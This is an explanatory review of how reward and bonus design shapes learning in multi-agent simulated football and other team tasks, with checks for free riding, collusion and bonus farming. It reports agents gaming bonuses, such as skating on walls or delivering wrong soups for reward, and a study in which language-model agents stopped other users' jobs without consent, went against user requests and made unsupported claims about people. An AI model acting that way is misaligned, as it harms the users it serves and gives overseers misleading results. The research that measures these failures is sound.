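Potential-based shaping can influence which equilibrium the players learn, but doesn't determine it. Devlin and Kudenko show that for several common learning algorithms, the extra reward has the same effect as using the potentials as the player's first guesses of how good each state is. This changes what the player tries first, and so what its teammates experience. Suppose everyone pressing and everyone sitting back are both equilibria. A potential that favours having the ball far up the pitch may lead the team to press, even if sitting back would win more matches. In the earlier studies that Devlin and Kudenko cite, potentials made better equilibria more likely, but this depends on how well the designer chooses them.

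Potential-based shaping also doesn't remove a conflict of interest. If agent A is rewarded only for the goals it scores, no potential will make passing better for it than shooting. A large enough bonus for each pass will, because it changes which policy is best. A designer should therefore use potentials to speed up learning when the incentives are already right, and a shared reward or a bonus that changes the best policy when they are not.

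### One policy for the bonuses and another for the goals

Many useful bonuses are hard to write as potentials, because a potential depends on the state of the game and not on what a player has just done. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let players learn from ordinary bonuses without making the bonuses part of the final goal. Their method, IRAT, gives each player an individual policy, which learns from the player's own bonuses, and a team policy, which learns only from the team reward. Training works like this:

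1. The individual policies play the matches. They find useful skills quickly because they receive frequent bonuses.
2. The team policy learns from the same matches. It corrects for the fact that another policy chose the actions by giving more weight to actions it would have chosen more often itself.
3. Early in training, a penalty for being too different draws the team policy towards the individual policy, so it picks up basic skills. This penalty fades to zero.
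4. A second penalty grows over the same period and draws the individual policy towards the team policy, so the matches come to include more of the play that leads to goals.
5. The individual policy also compares how likely the two policies are to choose each action. It makes larger changes when its bonuses push it towards the team policy and smaller ones when they push it away.

After training, only the team policy plays. If the rewards were blended instead, one policy would have to do well on both, and the designer would have to find the right weights.

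In the football test, four outfield players attacked in one half of the pitch against the built-in team. The team reward was 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. Players got a bonus of 0.4 for a completed pass, so three completed passes were worth more than a goal. They also got 0.16 for a shot from a good position, and penalties for things like losing the ball or running offside.

With IRAT, the players averaged six goals a game after 5 million training steps. The other methods needed at least 20 million steps to do as well. Players trained only on their bonuses improved quickly at first but began to score less after about 15 million steps, because they had found ways to earn bonuses that didn't lead to goals. When Wang and colleagues added the bonuses to the team reward, the players also learned quickly but ended up scoring less than with IRAT.

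Players trained only on goals caught up with IRAT near the end of the 50 million steps, so in this test the bonuses sped up learning but didn't lead to better play in the end. The opponents were weak, at a difficulty of 0.05 on a scale that goes up to 1. Despite the large bonus for passing, players in every group mostly dribbled into the penalty area and shot, which was enough to beat the built-in team.

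Wang and colleagues tested deliberately flawed bonuses in games simpler than football. In one, four agents had to find two landmarks, and a landmark counted only if at least two agents reached it together. At every step, each agent paid a penalty based on its distance from the nearest landmark still to be found. Finding the first landmark suddenly raised the penalty because the next one was further away, so agents learned to stop just short of it. Agents trained with the other methods found at most one landmark, while IRAT agents learned to accept the higher penalty and earned more team reward.

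In another game, three agents had to reach a target at the same moment. The target was too small for them to do this without colliding, but their bonuses penalised collisions. The bonuses helped them approach the target but discouraged the final step. IRAT agents reached the target together far more often than agents using other methods. These results suggest that IRAT can recover from a badly chosen bonus, at least in small games where agents can feasibly earn the team reward.

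### Crowding the ball and shooting too early

Players in simulated football often crowd around the ball and shoot from too far away. Both faults can result from bonuses that ignore the situation. If each player gets a bonus for winning the ball, they all have a reason to chase it, even though the team needs only one or two to do so.

A fixed bonus for shooting has a similar effect. Suppose a player can either shoot now and score with probability 0.05, or try to dribble closer, which succeeds half the time and gives it a shot that scores with probability 0.3. If every shot earns a bonus b, shooting now is worth 0.05 + b, and dribbling first is worth 0.5 × (0.3 + b), or 0.15 + 0.5b. The player shoots too early whenever b is above 0.2. If the distant shot earned only a tenth of the close shot's bonus b, dribbling would be better for any b.

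*Construction of Football Agents by Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Relative Positional Information* (Wakabayashi, Yamazaki and Ohara, 2025) used data from 95 matches in Japan's top division to make rewards depend on the situation. It divided half the pitch into 40 areas and scaled the bonus for a shot by how often real players shot from the same area. It also added a reward for good positioning, based on features such as a player's distance from its teammates, the defenders and the goal.

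Inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would produce it, determined how much each feature should count. The method trains simulated players on a first guess at the weights, compares their positions with those of real players, and adjusts the weights until the positions are close.

They tested the result with four attackers against eight defenders. They compared the simulated and real distributions of positions using KL divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Over all attackers, it was 0.060, compared with 0.095 for players trained with an earlier method that also learned from real matches and 0.158 for players trained with a standard method.

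The result for shooting is less clear. Real players shot from an average distance of 0.245, where 1 is half the length of the pitch. Players trained with the new reward shot from 0.221 and those trained with the standard method from 0.255, so the standard method was closer to real play. Shooting from nearer the goal than real players do may be a good thing, but Wakabayashi and colleagues measured resemblance to real players, not goals scored.

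The crowding result has a similar limit, because players trained with the standard method in the test tended to drift away from the player with the ball instead of crowding it. The new reward kept them at more realistic distances, but this doesn't show that it would break up a crowd. A reward learned from real matches can also copy a pattern without the reason for it. One of the learned weights went the wrong way, rewarding two of the three players without the ball for having defenders between themselves and the ball, which makes it harder to receive a pass.

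Crowding also has simpler remedies. TiZero's players lose 0.001 when teammates stand too close together, ten times what the team earns for holding the ball for one step. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* used potentials to encourage players to keep a minimum distance from teammates in KeepAway, a robot-football exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. A potential is safer when bunching up is sometimes useful, such as when defending a corner, because it doesn't change which policies are equilibria.

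### Bonuses written by a language model

Choosing bonuses by hand takes a lot of trial and error, and a language model can do some of it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* had GPT-6.1 Sol write the rewards for two cooking games and a foraging game, each with two players. The model wrote a short program with up to 12 reward terms. Players trained on the program's rewards plus the task reward, but the researchers judged the program only by the task reward that the players earned, so generous bonuses did not improve its score unless they helped with the task.

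The cooking game's original bonuses included a reward of 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even if it didn't match the order. In 150 test episodes, players trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups, all of them wrong. Nearly all contained one onion instead of the required three. A designer who looked only at the total reward during training might have thought the players were doing well.

The language model also received measurements of what each program encouraged. For example, a fixed test replayed a moment from an earlier game twice, once with a player picking up a wrong soup and once with the player standing still, to see which choice the program rewarded more. The model used this information to revise the program and try again.

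Its first revision penalised wrong soups, and the players stopped making them but didn't make any right ones. The score rose to 110.7 when the model also split the bonus for adding an ingredient between the two cooks, and to 128.7 when it gave the supplier some credit for a finished soup. In this kitchen one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, so both need a reason to take part. In the control mentioned earlier, where only the cook who placed an ingredient got credit, the average score fell to 0.4.

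| Source of the rewards | Score in the kitchen with a supplier | Score in the second kitchen | Share of maximum score in foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Bonuses written by hand | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Language model without the measurements | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Language model with the measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

Each score is an average of five training runs, and the runs vary a lot. In the first kitchen, the 95 per cent interval for the advantage over handwritten bonuses runs from −8.8 to 50.3. The advantage over the same model without the measurements is clearer in that kitchen, but it is small in the second, where the model found and fixed the problem with wrong soups without them. Each search ran only once per game, so a second search might produce a better or worse program.

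In the foraging game, the handwritten bonus caused a problem much like crowding the ball. Two players had to collect each piece of food together, but the bonus rewarded each player for approaching the piece nearest to itself, even when this led it away from the piece they could reach together soonest. The revised program rewarded progress towards that shared target instead. In football, a similar check would compare a player's reward for chasing the ball with its reward for covering a space that a teammate has left.

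### Rules for choosing bonuses

These results suggest an order in which a designer can work:

1. Train on goals alone first, with little or no discounting. If the team improves fast enough, it doesn't need bonuses.
2. Write bonuses for field position and possession as potentials. Use the same discount factor as the players, set the final potential to zero, and give each player both the gains and the losses from its own potential.
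3. For any other bonus, write a simple scripted team that collects it and never shoots. If this team can earn nearly as much in a match as a team that scores, reduce the bonus or limit how often players can collect it.
4. Reward a pass when it leads to a goal, as Song and colleagues did with assists, instead of rewarding every completed pass. If the team still doesn't pass, train it against opponents who press.
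5. Check who receives each bonus. When an event needs two players, reward both.
6. Reduce the bonuses to zero before the end of training, or keep them in a separate policy as IRAT does. If the team gets worse once they are gone, continue training on goals before deciding that it needs them.
7. Choose between versions of the team by their match results against opponents they haven't trained with, and leave the bonuses out of the comparison.

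## How reward choices change simulated sports teams

Match results show which version of a team is better, but not why. To learn what a reward does, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the players, algorithm and opponent the same, and look at how the team plays as well as how often it scores. Tucker Balch did this in 1997 with teams of four simulated robots.

### Four forwards and no goalkeeper

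In *Learning Roles*, Balch used a simplified game of football in which walls kept the ball in play and each goal was as wide as the field. Each robot chose what to do based only on whether it was behind the ball. In either situation it could move to the ball, get behind the ball, or drop into the back third of the field, so it had nine possible policies. The opposing team had three forwards and a goalkeeper, with the same skills but a fixed, hand-written strategy. All four first got behind the ball, and then the forwards moved to it while the goalkeeper stayed back.

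Balch compared two rewards. Under the team reward, every robot got 1 when its team scored and −1 when it conceded. Under the individual reward, only the robot closest to the ball at that moment got the 1 or −1. Ten teams trained on each reward, and each team played 100 games of ten goals.

| | Team reward | Reward for the closest robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | won 6–4 | lost 4–6 |
| Roles learned | one forward, one or two goalkeepers, one or two "mid-backs" | four forwards |
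| Policy changes per game after 100 games | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A mid-back always tried to get behind the ball, wherever it was. All ten teams with the team reward developed this mixture of roles, while all ten with the individual reward ended up with four identical forwards. These forwards followed the same policy as the opponent's forwards, so once training had settled, the two sides differed only in one robot, which was a forward on the learning team and a goalkeeper on the opponent's.

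The individual reward discouraged defending because a robot near its own goal is often the closest teammate to the ball when the team concedes and almost never when it scores. Suppose a team with one defender wins 6–4, and the defender is closest for three of the goals conceded and none of the goals scored. Its individual reward is −3. Now suppose it joins the attack, the team loses 4–6, and each of the four robots is closest for an equal share of the goals at both ends. Its reward is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Joining the attack raises its own reward by 2.5 but lowers its three teammates' combined reward by 6.5. Under the team reward, the same move lowers its reward from 2 to −2.

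The individual reward's one advantage was that the robots settled on a policy sooner. With the team reward, some teams still had one robot switching between goalkeeper and mid-back after 100 games. They won anyway, and the average of 6–4 includes the early games when they were still learning. But Balch tested only one opponent, and the same robots might have learned other roles against a team with a different weakness.

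### The same comparison in foraging

The result reversed when robots were given a foraging task. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch trained teams of up to eight robots to find red and blue objects and take each to the bin of its colour. The individual reward went only to the robot that delivered an object, while the team reward went to every robot whenever any robot delivered one. Teams with the individual reward collected more, and did as well as the best hand-programmed team. Teams with the team reward again became the most diverse, but this time the more diverse teams collected less.

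Balch wasn't certain of the reason, but he suggested that football needs several players, while a robot can forage alone. This fits the distinction between aligned and learnable rewards in the section on credit. Each delivery adds one object to the team's total, so a robot that delivers more usually helps the team, unless it gets in the others' way or takes objects they were about to collect. The individual reward is therefore close to aligned in foraging, and other robots' deliveries add no noise to it. In football, the individual reward was just as easy to learn from, but the robots learned the wrong behaviour.

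Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out when different roles can raise a team's reward. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One function turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and a second combines the scores into the team's reward. The "heterogeneity gain" is the team's best possible reward when agents may divide their effort differently, minus its best possible reward when they must all divide it the same way.

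Suppose two players each divide one unit of effort between attack and defence, and the team's reward is the lower of its two task scores. If a task's score is the largest effort any one player puts into it, two players who split their effort equally score 0.5 on both tasks, so the team's reward is 0.5. If one attacks and the other defends, both scores are 1 and so is the reward, so specialising raises the reward by 0.5. But if a task's score is the players' average effort, specialists also score 0.5 on each task, and specialising doesn't raise the reward.

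Specialising helps if a task's score always rises when the same total effort is spread less evenly among the agents, unless the best plan in which all agents divide their effort the same way puts every agent on one task. It can't help if the score never rises. Football with a goalkeeper looks like the first case, since one committed defender is worth more than four players who each defend a quarter of the time. Foraging is closer to the second, because the objects each agent collects are added together.

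This explains whether a team needs roles, but not whether its agents will learn them. Balch's foraging robots took on different roles they didn't need, probably because some of them hadn't learned the best policy from a noisy reward. In Cleanup, agents that shared everything also specialised, but too many of them became cleaners. A designer who sees players taking different roles should still check that the team is scoring more.

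### From chasing the ball to passing it

Balch gave his robots ready-made skills. DeepMind's simulated footballers had to learn to run first. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained two-a-side teams of humanoid players, each of which moves by choosing target positions for 56 joints about 33 times a second. Training had three stages:

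1. *Movement.* Separate policies earned reward for copying short clips from an hour and three quarters of motion-capture recordings of footballers. The researchers then trained a single controller to reproduce all of these movements.
2. *Drills.* Players practised following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant target. The main rewards were for staying near the target, keeping the ball near it, or scoring, with bonuses for things like moving towards the ball.
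3. *Matches.* Both players on a team got 1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. There were two bonuses, one for how fast the ball moved towards the opponents' goal and one for how fast a player approached the ball, which only the teammate closest to the ball could earn. A penalty discouraged movements that were too unlike those learned in the drills.

Sixteen agents trained by playing one another in 45-second football matches. Occasionally, the training system replaced a weak agent with a copy of another and slightly changed the copy's settings, including the weight on each reward. It judged agents by whether they won, so the weight on a bonus would tend to fall if the bonus made agents more active but led them to lose.

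Liu and colleagues used several measurements to test whether the players were cooperating. They counted how often exactly one teammate was within 2 metres of the ball. They moved the ball or one player to a random place and measured how much an agent's choice of action changed. They also set up a five-second test in which one player had the ball deep in its own half, a teammate waited on one wing, and two defenders stood in the middle.

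| Measure | Early in training | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with exactly one teammate near the ball | falling | over 0.85 |
| Influence of the ball compared with the teammate | 40 times as large | less than 5 times |
| Influence of the ball compared with an opponent | 700 times as large | about 10 times |
| Kicks towards the teammate's wing in the test | under 50% | 60% |

For roughly the first 24 hours, players learned to get up, run and reach the ball, and both teammates crowded around it. Then they began to spread out. By the end, 6 per cent of touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40 per cent of those passes travelled more than 10 metres. The player without the ball also moved into better positions. Liu and colleagues measured this with off-ball scoring opportunity, a statistic used to analyse human football. It is high when a player controls an area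 that a pass can reach and from which a goal is likely.

The 60 per cent in the passing test is not much better than the 50 per cent a player would get by ignoring its teammate. But the agents also came to predict more goals when the ball travelled towards the teammate than when it travelled away, and the two results together are stronger evidence of cooperation than the passing test alone.

The players weren't rewarded for passing or keeping apart. Liu and colleagues attribute the change to pressure from improving opponents. That is plausible, but every version of the team trained against improving opponents, so they can't rule out that six weeks of training with the same rewards against a fixed team would have been enough. In an earlier DeepMind study that used the same kind of training with simpler bodies, *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a form of teamwork also appeared: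 one player crossed the ball from the sideline and another changed direction to receive it.

### Paying for teamwork directly

Liu and colleagues also tested whether rewarding teamwork would produce more of it. They added one bonus for kicking the ball towards a teammate and another for spreading out to control more of the pitch. They kept the drills, the low-level controller and the 13 evaluation opponents the same, and trained three groups of 16 agents with each set of rewards.

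The extra bonuses made the teams somewhat worse. Players ran, got up and kept the ball about as well as before, but the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30 per cent lower. Most measures of teamwork hardly changed. Part of the loss may have come from the tuning method, which had only 16 agents to find good weights for a longer list of rewards.

Removing the existing bonuses was far more damaging. Players that still had the drills but were rewarded only for goals learned to score, but they moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall. Keeping the bonuses and removing the drills also failed. In two of three attempts the players crossed the pitch by rolling, and in the third they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. The players needed the drills and simple bonuses to learn to move well, but they seem to have learned teamwork well enough from goals.

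Game developers have had similar trouble. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents trained to play a team sport on skates, with all teammates getting the same reward for progress and goals. Extra rewards for passing did not work. The developers also tried to encourage skating on the walls by giving the player with the ball a reward of at most 0.003, compared with 2 for a point. The agents stopped playing the game and skated on the walls instead.

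Human feedback may be a better way to encourage teamwork. In *M3HF* (2025), people gave advice in several phases of training, such as telling agents to run into space. In five-a-side Google Research Football against the hard built-in team, players trained this way won more often and moved more without the ball than those trained with three other methods. Advice given in phases can address the players' current mistakes, which a fixed bonus can't do. But the comparison was with other complete methods, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the advice about teamwork.

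### Different players under one reward

Teammates in many simulations share one neural network, which lets them learn from one another's experience but also makes them act the same way in the same situation. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) kept the reward fixed and varied how differently the players were allowed to behave.

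They measured diversity by asking how differently two teammates would act on the same observation, and averaging over many observations and all pairs. To set it, they built each player's policy from a part that all players share and a part of its own:

policy of player i = shared part + (target diversity / current diversity) × own part

where current diversity means the diversity of the players' own parts. A target of zero gives identical players, and a larger target forces them further apart.

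All players shared a reward for goals scored and conceded, plus a smaller one for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. They trained first on an empty pitch, then against a hand-coded team that gradually grew stronger. In two-a-side matches, identical players usually both chased the ball, leaving nobody to defend when an opponent got past them. Moderately diverse teams did best and learned to pass, with one player heading for goal while the other took the ball past a defender.

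The five-a-side results were similar. A score of 1 means that the learning team scored in every match, and −1 means that the opponents did. When players could move the ball only by running into it, teams with controlled diversity averaged about 1, while teams of identical players averaged 0.75. One of the diverse players became a goalkeeper, staying in front of its goal and making several saves. When players could also kick, those on teams with no limit on diversity became so different that they no longer benefited from shared skills, and they failed to learn the game.

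The best team of each kind did equally well against the hand-written opponents they had trained with, scoring almost every time. Bettini and colleagues then had these two teams play each other 10,000 times. The diverse team won 50.6 per cent of the matches, and the identical team won only some of the rest, because a match could end without a goal. The diverse team also had more of the ball and spent more time in its opponent's half.

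So a team can change from crowding to passing without any change in its reward. Its players also don't need different policies to play different roles. DeepMind's teams each consisted of two copies of the same agent, and the copies still learned that only one of them should go to the ball. Each copy sees the pitch from its own position, so the same policy can send the nearer one to the ball and the other upfield. Similarly, Amir and colleagues found that as they gave agents more information, teams gained less from having separate policies, until the gain disappeared.

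Bettini and colleagues found a weakness in identical players by giving players different bodies. They trained teams with a large, slow goalkeeper, medium-sized defenders and small, fast attackers, all from fixed starting positions. When the players then started in a line in random order, the diverse players kept the roles that suited their bodies. The identical players all played the same way, because they had been inferring their roles from where they started.

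Differences in training may also explain why DeepMind's identical players spread out and those in Bettini and colleagues' five-a-side teams didn't. DeepMind's players trained for about 500 times as many steps, had a memory of the match so far and faced opponents that were also learning. Forcing players apart may therefore produce roles with less training than identical players would need to find them.

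### When the reward isn't the cause

The effect of a reward can depend heavily on the algorithm and the opponent, as an experiment at Electronic Arts shows. In *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a simple simulator of a team sport, starting with one player on each side. Some agents were rewarded only for goals, with 1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. Others also got 0.8 for gaining the ball and −0.8 for losing it. DQN, or deep Q-network, is an algorithm that learns to predict the value of each action.

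| Algorithm | Opponent | Reward | Share of all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | hand-written | goals | 22% |
| DQN | hand-written | goals and possession | 80% |
| PPO | hand-written | goals and possession | no goals by either side |
| PPO | trained DQN agent | goals and possession | 86% |

Only the reward changes between the first two rows, and the agent goes from losing heavily to winning heavily. Only the algorithm changes between the second and third rows. The PPO agent learned to wander around its own half with the ball until time ran out, because the hand-written opponent never chased it there. In the last row, PPO with the same reward dominates a different opponent. That opponent had stopped learning, so the agent may have found a weakness that a learning opponent would have fixed. A researcher who had tried only PPO against the hand-written team might have blamed the possession bonus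 for the wandering.

Zhao and colleagues then trained one agent in a two-a-side game, with hand-written programs controlling its teammate and both opponents. When the agent got the possession reward each time its team gained or lost the ball, it learned nothing useful and the team lost. When it got the reward only for gaining or losing the ball itself, it scored 54 per cent of all goals, its teammate 20 per cent and the opponents 26 per cent.

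This result is compatible with Balch's finding that teams did better with a team reward, because only one player was learning here. Its teammate already knew how to play, so there was no danger of all the players abandoning defence. The team version of the bonus also rewarded the learner for much of what its teammate did, which made the learner's own effect harder to detect. The individual bonus had a drawback not visible in the score, which was that the teammate had the ball only 18 per cent of the time, less than either opponent. A second learner in its place might have had little chance to learn.

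In more recent work, algorithms given the same reward still perform very differently. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, trained three-a-side teams with three algorithms for seven days each. The players got rewards for goals, for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, for moving towards the ball, and for keeping their distance from teammates. The teams then played a 5,000-game league with five copies of each algorithm and five teams that played at random.

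The new algorithm, TAAC, had the best rating and win rate, with PPO close behind. TAAC's players kept an attacking formation and dropped back together when necessary. PPO's players all shared one policy, but one often kept goal while the others crowded around the ball. The third algorithm's players, MAAC's, all chased the ball despite the bonus for keeping apart. MAAC learned too slowly to reach the later stages of training, in which teams play past versions of themselves, so the crowding may have been caused by the opponents it trained against as well as by the algorithm.

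TAAC's lead over PPO has more than one possible explanation. TAAC's players can use one another's observations during a match, which PPO's can't, and TAAC's training discourages teammates from processing information in the same way. Testing these two features separately would show whether the team benefited from better communication or from more varied players.

Computing power is another possible cause. TiZero, the football system with a passing bonus, needed 45 days of training on large computers to master eleven-a-side Google Research Football, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). Song and colleagues' goals-only team needed only hours, but it had to beat the simulator's built-in team, an easier target. Comparing the two therefore gives almost no evidence about whether TiZero's bonuses helped. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated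 Football Games* (2025) uses a better design for studying algorithms. It keeps the simulator's plain goal reward in eleven-a-side matches and changes how the players explore.

### From simulated players to real clubs

Even in simulation, results don't always hold when the number of players changes. In *Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to full 11 vs 11 simulated robotic football*, Smit, Engelbrecht and colleagues trained agents in a simple two-dimensional simulator with one graphics processor. In full matches, agents that had trained with all 22 players won more often than agents that had trained with four. Most of the experiments above used between two and five players a side, so a designer should repeat them at full size before relying on them, and a coach should be even more careful.

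The simulations also leave out fatigue, one thing that makes incentives difficult for people. DeepMind's players never get tired, so when they run back to defend they give up only the chance to do something else. Two players who share the reward for winning can't gain by saving their energy and leaving the work to a teammate, as Holmström's workers can. A team bonus could therefore encourage less defending among real players than it does in this simulator.

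*Presenting Multiagent Challenges in Team Sports Analytics* (Radke and Orchard, 2023) discusses what research on multi-agent systems could offer clubs in football, ice hockey and basketball. Radke then worked for the Chicago Blackhawks ice hockey club. They point out that traditional statistics mostly measure attacking play, even for defenders. Cameras and sensors in the top leagues now record every player's position several times a second, but it is still a research problem to value a run that draws a defender away when the ball never arrives. A player's statistics also depend on his teammates, as in Skinner's basketball model.

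Paying every player for goals can recreate the problem with Balch's goalkeeper. An ice hockey team may use one group of forwards to score and another to stop the opponents' best players, with the groups replacing each other about once a minute. Paying both groups for goals gives the second a reason to neglect its job. Off-ball scoring opportunity and similar statistics could help a club recognise good positioning, but paying players for them is riskier. DeepMind rewarded simulated teams in a similar way, for controlling more of the pitch, and those teams were slightly worse.

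Radke and Orchard also suggest that a player's incentives may sometimes pull him away from the team's strategy, and that opponents could learn to predict when. The basketball evidence on last-second heaves and on later pay for assists points to such a pull, but it doesn't show how a particular bonus clause would change a player's behavior.

None of the simulations described here has tested a payment scheme that clubs use, such as a salary with bonuses for goals, appearances and wins, so we can't use them to work out how large a real player's goal bonus should be. In 2023, Radke and Orchard knew of no work that used sport to develop or test AI models of clubs' financial strategies.

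A first test could retrain copies of a simulated team that already plays well on team reward, each under a different contract. It could check the prediction from the pass-or-shoot example that a player with A's chances should keep shooting unless his reward for an assist is more than 60 per cent of his reward for a goal. The experimenter would record passes, positions and results under each contract. The opponents would keep learning, and one player would tire so that effort has a downside.

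Salaries would be harder to simulate. A fixed salary has no effect on a player that learns from a single match, because it is the same whatever the player does. Much of a real player's incentive comes from his next contract, which depends on what other clubs notice and will pay for. To include that incentive, a simulation would need to run for several seasons, with clubs that bid for players based on their statistics. If those clubs valued goals more than defending, a player could have a reason to leave his position even under a contract that paid him only for wins.

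## Testing a team for free riding, collusion and cheating

A team that wins most of its matches can still have bad incentives. Ten good players can win despite an eleventh who does nothing, and two teams that train only against each other can both earn high rewards because neither defends. A designer has to freeze the policies and disturb the team to find such faults.

### Five checks on a trained team

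The procedure below is a proposal. It combines tests from earlier sections with a method for seeing how agents cope with strangers.

1. Score the team on the real objective. Play matches with every training bonus switched off, and compare the results with the training reward.
2. Replace one member at a time, first with a player that stands still and then with an average player for that position. The first swap shows whether the member does anything useful, and the second whether it does it well.
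3. Change the partners and the opponents.
4. Compare each member's share of the reward with its share of the work, such as running, tackling and passing.
5. Retrain one member on its own reward, to learn whether it could gain by acting against the team even if it doesn't do so yet.

The second check takes many matches. If a team wins about half the time, the designer needs about 800 matches with each line-up before a difference of five percentage points is twice its standard error. Replacing each of the eleven players in turn therefore takes about 9,600 matches, including those with the full team. Replacing one player at a time can also mislead, because two defenders who cover for each other may both look useless until the designer replaces both at once.

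*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) provides a protocol for the third check. The agents under test, called the focal population, already know the environment but must play, without further training, alongside a background population they have never met. In Cleanup, for example, a designer could put one agent among reliable cleaners and then among agents that never clean. An agent that picks apples in the first group and cleans in the second is adapting sensibly. If it picks apples in both, it is either free riding or has never learned to clean.

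Testing a team against new opponents matters as much as testing it with new partners. Berner and colleagues had OpenAI Five play 20 per cent of its training games against past versions of itself. This adds variety, but a team and its past versions may share bad habits, so the final test needs opponents from a separate training run.

### From symptom to design choice

| Failure | How it shows | What to revisit |
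|---|---|---|
| Idle member | A motionless replacement does just as well | Individual credit, or who bears the cost of effort |
| Ball hogging | The team scores more when the player has to pass | Sharing weight, or opponents that don't adapt |
| Bonus farming | Training reward rises but results don't | Size and form of the bonuses |
| Collusion with opponents | Both sides' rewards rise together, then fall against strangers | Whether the two sides' rewards add up to zero |

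An idle left back may be free riding, or it may never have learned to defend. To find out which, the designer can take away the other defenders. If the left back starts defending, it can defend and has been leaving the work to others, perhaps because it alone is penalized for the energy it uses. Applying that penalty to the whole team would remove this incentive. If the left back stays idle, it probably hasn't learned to defend and needs individual credit.

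To test a suspected ball hog, the designer can save the game whenever the player is about to shoot, then replay the attack with a pass. Suppose the team scores more with the pass. If the player was rewarded mostly for its own goals in training, a higher sharing weight should make it pass more. If it already shares rewards fully, its training opponents may never have learned to mark it. The designer can diagnose crowding with similar replays in which one of the players chasing the ball is sent elsewhere.

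Collusion with opponents is easy to miss because both teams look successful. Suppose each side earns 0.05 for a completed pass, and they take turns passing undisturbed. With 100 passes each, both sides earn 5 per match, whereas any goals they exchanged would cancel out. The arrangement can last if a side that starts pressing gets pressed in return. Subtracting the opponents' reward from each side's own, as Berner and colleagues did, leaves both with 0 and removes the reason to cooperate. But this works only within a match. If a draw would send both teams into the next round and eliminate a third, they both gain by not attacking.

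### One agent for everyone, or one each

With language-model agents, a designer can also compare the team with a single agent that does the whole job. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) makes this comparison in 77 scenarios where several users need the same limited resource. Either one agent serves all the users, or each user has their own agent and the agents can exchange messages. The scenarios come from four environments. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers want their fixes merged before a software release. The third is a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, and in the fourth, personal assistants place a group order or booking.

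The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows are percentages of the best possible value. The third row is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Environment | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
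| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders, a single agent's final order respected one user's explicit request, such as wanting only a side dish, about twice as often as a team's. Teams that couldn't send messages did far worse with the token budget, at 7 per cent for Opus 5 and 2 per cent for Sonnet 5. In the clinic, though, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0 per cent, against 69.5 per cent with them), since agents could still read shared patient notes.

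As token-budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The jobs started automatically, so an idle agent was not free riding but leaving its own user's jobs to compete for tokens with everyone else's. The teams lacked an agent that decided which jobs to drop.

Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. The GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a designer who looked only at the group's score would have encouraged it.

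In the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often sent urgent patients away with an alternative, such as a place on a waiting list, while Opus 5 agents tended to book them for a later day. GPT-5.6 Terra agents in teams without messages sometimes stopped answering calls altogether. With group orders, agents of all four models tested made edits that went against the user's request in 65 to 77 per cent of runs. The two Claude models also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs, according to a Claude model serving as judge. Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against human ones.

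No single remedy worked everywhere:

| Environment | What helped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | A team lead told to rank jobs by value | Better than one agent with 4 or 8 users, but not in the largest teams |
| Software release | Telling agents the priority order and dropping the last fix | 97% of the best value for both Claude models |
| Clinic | Instructions to book the same day, use second-hand information and finish before ending the call | 95.3% for Opus 5, 91.8% for Sonnet 5 |
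| Group orders | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages | Rescued 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of Sonnet 5 runs |

When the failed group orders were simply rerun, Opus 5 succeeded 45.5 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 30.3 per cent. Letting only a lead check out did no better. The team leads' success with the token budget may have come partly from having a clearer goal, since they were told to put tokens where they would do the most good, while the single agent was told to do its best for everyone.

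These remedies matter for a designer considering changing the reward, because a better incentive can't make an agent act on a message it hasn't seen. In the group orders, a teammate had sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of runs, but that agent had the request in view when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent.

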